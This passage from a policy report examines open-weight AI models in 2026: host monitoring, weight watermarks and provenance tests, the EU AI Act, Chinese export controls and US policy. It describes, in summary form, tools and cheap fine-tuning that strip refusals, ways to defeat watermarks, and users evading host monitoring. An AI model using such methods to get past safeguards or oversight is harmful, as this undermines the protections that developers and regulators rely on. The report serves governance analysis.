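There is also a case for leaving modified models up. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Security teams sometimes need a model that will discuss real attacks, as Hugging Face's own investigators did. A site could require an account and a stated purpose for such downloads, but this does little once one person shares the files, as happened with LLaMA despite its application form.

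### Companies that run models for others

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has much the same control over its customers as the developer of a closed model. The company's filters still work even if the model itself no longer refuses requests.

A lot of use passes through these companies. Chinese models were the three most used in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many hosts, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Few hosts there seem to offer models without safeguards. Sokhansanj found only one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025.

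In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what people do with hosted models. Fifteen rely on technology that large companies already use commercially. But Ansari found them ready only where the host cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. A host can lie about which model it is running, and a user can spread suspicious requests across many accounts. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that runs the servers itself.

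Cloud companies that rent out whole machines see much less. They know who pays and how many chips the customer uses, but normally do not read the text the customer's model produces. Ansari discusses proposals to make these companies verify the identity of customers who train advanced models. Such checks are practical for a few large, long jobs but harder for the many small ones. The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took 34 chip-hours, about as much as an ordinary student project, so any threshold high enough to exempt student projects would also exempt the attack.

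Logging also reduces privacy for honest customers. A host that keeps every request to look for misuse will have their medical questions and company secrets on file, which is one reason people run models locally. If a government requires more monitoring, some of those customers may move to hosts in other countries or buy their own hardware.

### Tracing where a model came from

An investigator who finds a harmful model may want to know which published model it is based on. Developers can prepare for this by putting a watermark in the weights before release. The watermark can be a planted behaviour, such as an unusual answer to a secret question, or a faint numerical pattern.

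Suppose a developer secretly assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of a model's 7 billion weights. It adds 0.000002 to every weight with a +1 and subtracts 0.000002 from every weight with a −1. To check a suspect model, it multiplies each weight *w* by its secret number *s* and takes the average over all *n* weights:

score = (*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*w*ₙ) ÷ *n*

In an unmarked model, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, chance alone would put the score about 0.00000024 above or below zero. The marked model scores about 0.000002, more than eight times as much, although the mark changed each weight by only a ten-thousandth of its typical size. Rounding changes individual weights by more than that, but those changes are unrelated to the secret numbers, so they mostly cancel too.

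Casper and colleagues report that some marks of this kind are hard to remove, but that an attacker can defeat them by combining several modifications. Distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's answers, also defeats them because the new model has different weights. Marks in the text a model writes are weaker still, and can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning, pruning (deleting less important weights) or merging (averaging the weights of several models).

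Investigators can also check whether one model was derived from another when there is no identifying mark. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights are unrelated. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's, and a statistical test can detect the resemblance. Testing one pair takes little compute, but comparing every pair of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take 4.5 trillion tests. Comparing each model with 100 well-known originals would take 300 million. The tests are less reliable for merged or distilled models, and when people deliberately disguise a model's origin.

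Most of these tests need the suspect model's weights, which companies that sell access to a product do not usually publish. For example, Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, is built on a version of Kimi, but customers use it through Cursor's service. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that needs only a model's output.

Even a successful test identifies only the model. Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, so a mark cannot show whose copy an attacker used. Tracing is more useful for enforcing licences and telling businesses which models they are running. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers disclose which models theirs are based on, which would be simpler than testing but depends on their honesty. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded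 models from 2025 and found that none mentioned any way to trace them.

### Which rules can stop a release

Some laws can prevent a developer from publishing a model. Others apply to people who already have copies.

| Rule | Before publication | After people have copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers must meet its duties to offer a model in the EU | The Commission can order a withdrawal and fine the developer |
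| China's draft export controls | Developers may need a licence | They exempt technology that is already public |
| US limits on government purchases | No effect | Agencies cannot buy the listed products |
| Proposed US disclosure rule | No effect | Companies would have to name the Chinese models they use |
| Laws against hacking and fraud | No effect | Courts can punish users whom investigators identify |

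### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU. Article 53 requires technical documentation for regulators, information for businesses that build on the model, a policy for obeying copyright law, and a public summary of the training data. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text.

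Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the two kinds of documentation, as long as they also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open-source if it bars commercial use or requires companies with many users to ask permission. Llama 2's licence, which required permission above 700 million monthly users, would therefore not have qualified for the exemption.

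The exemption also ends for models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, however free the licence is. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

For Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, this gives 1.2 × 10²⁴, about an eighth of the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token and would exceed the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens.

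Training computation is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Ansari notes that a developer can stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding an existing model. A user can also improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts, which doesn't add to the training computation.

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the Act. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the change. The threshold exempts a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its notes, but also almost anyone who removes safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 305 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, which is 0.06% of the original computation and about 1/600 of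 the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the Act, it can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model could only delete the official download and ask hosting sites to remove their copies.

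A fine matters most to a developer with customers or assets in Europe. A developer with neither could publish weights from abroad and ignore an order, although European hosts and businesses would still have reason to avoid the model.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

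The draft would therefore not affect existing copies of GLM-5.3 but could give Beijing a say over later models. The extent of its influence depends on which models the final list covers and how easily the ministry grants the simplified licences. Until the list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

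Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, had predicted in July that Beijing would become uneasy about its companies publishing models with easily removed safeguards. Until then, open releases had helped Chinese companies win users abroad and allowed the government to present AI as a benefit to the whole world.

### What the United States has done

The United States had not banned open-weight models by late November 2026. An executive order in June told agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. In July officials threatened sanctions against Chinese companies for training models on the output of American ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that they had not added any company to the Entity List for this by mid-October. It describes limits on government purchases and support for American competitors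 instead.

The Entity List restricts what American firms may sell to a foreign company. Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, so a listing does not by itself stop a model from being released or downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. The advanced chips needed to train a large model are one possible chokepoint, because a government can stop a shipment.

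In November the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. It told Reuters that it relied mostly on American models and ran the Chinese ones only through approved US providers. A disclosure rule would affect companies like Airbnb, which have a reputation to protect, but criminals would ignore it. Some honest companies might also be unable to comply, because people rename and adapt models without always saying where the originals came from.

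Two congressional committees investigated this kind of use for seven months. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), recommends building American alternatives, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats and penalising companies that copy American models. These proposals mostly concern a model's country of origin. A business that replaced Qwen with an American model would satisfy the committees' main concern, even if someone had removed its refusals.

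### Whether to restrict future releases

The main argument for restricting releases is that nobody can reverse a mistake. Özcan and colleagues want common standards to replace each developer's own judgement. The House Homeland Security Committee says that people can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars.

The committee also cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are better evidence of harm than a benchmark score. But if the attacker reached DeepSeek through a hosted service, the host could have intervened, and the case is weaker evidence that publishing weights is dangerous.

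Opponents worry that if only closed models were available, a few companies and their governments would decide who could use the strongest ones. The US order that cut off every Fable 5 user in June showed how suddenly people can lose access. Huang argues that open weights spread leadership in AI across more companies and institutions. His company, Nvidia, profits when more organisations buy chips to run their own models. Closed developers also have a financial interest, since they profit when fewer organisations do this. Uren cites a report that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

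Uren opposes a US ban on foreign open-weight models because the models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in defending against attacks. A ban on using them would take GLM-5.2 away from investigators like Hugging Face's, while attackers would still have it. A rule against publishing a model would also affect attackers, who could not download it unless someone leaked it.

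Such a rule would need support from several countries. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so an American rule against publishing would stop few of them. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour to protect American developers from some legal risks of publishing weights. More American releases would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models, but they would not make GLM-5.3 harder to obtain.

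The House committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at a cost of billions. The comparison is weaker for a model that a company runs on its own machines, because the developer cannot switch it off or raise its price. The company can still come to depend on later versions. If Beijing restricted exports or developers demanded payment, it would have to keep an ageing model or spend months replacing it.

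A ban on new releases would also leave every published model available for further training. Others with enough money could try to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking this way, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2's base model. Restrictions would therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities more than stop it.

A government could instead require outside tests before publication and block only models that fail. That would preserve most open releases and let evaluators act while the developer still had the only copy. Judging by CAISI's work on the GLM models, testing need not delay a release by more than a month.
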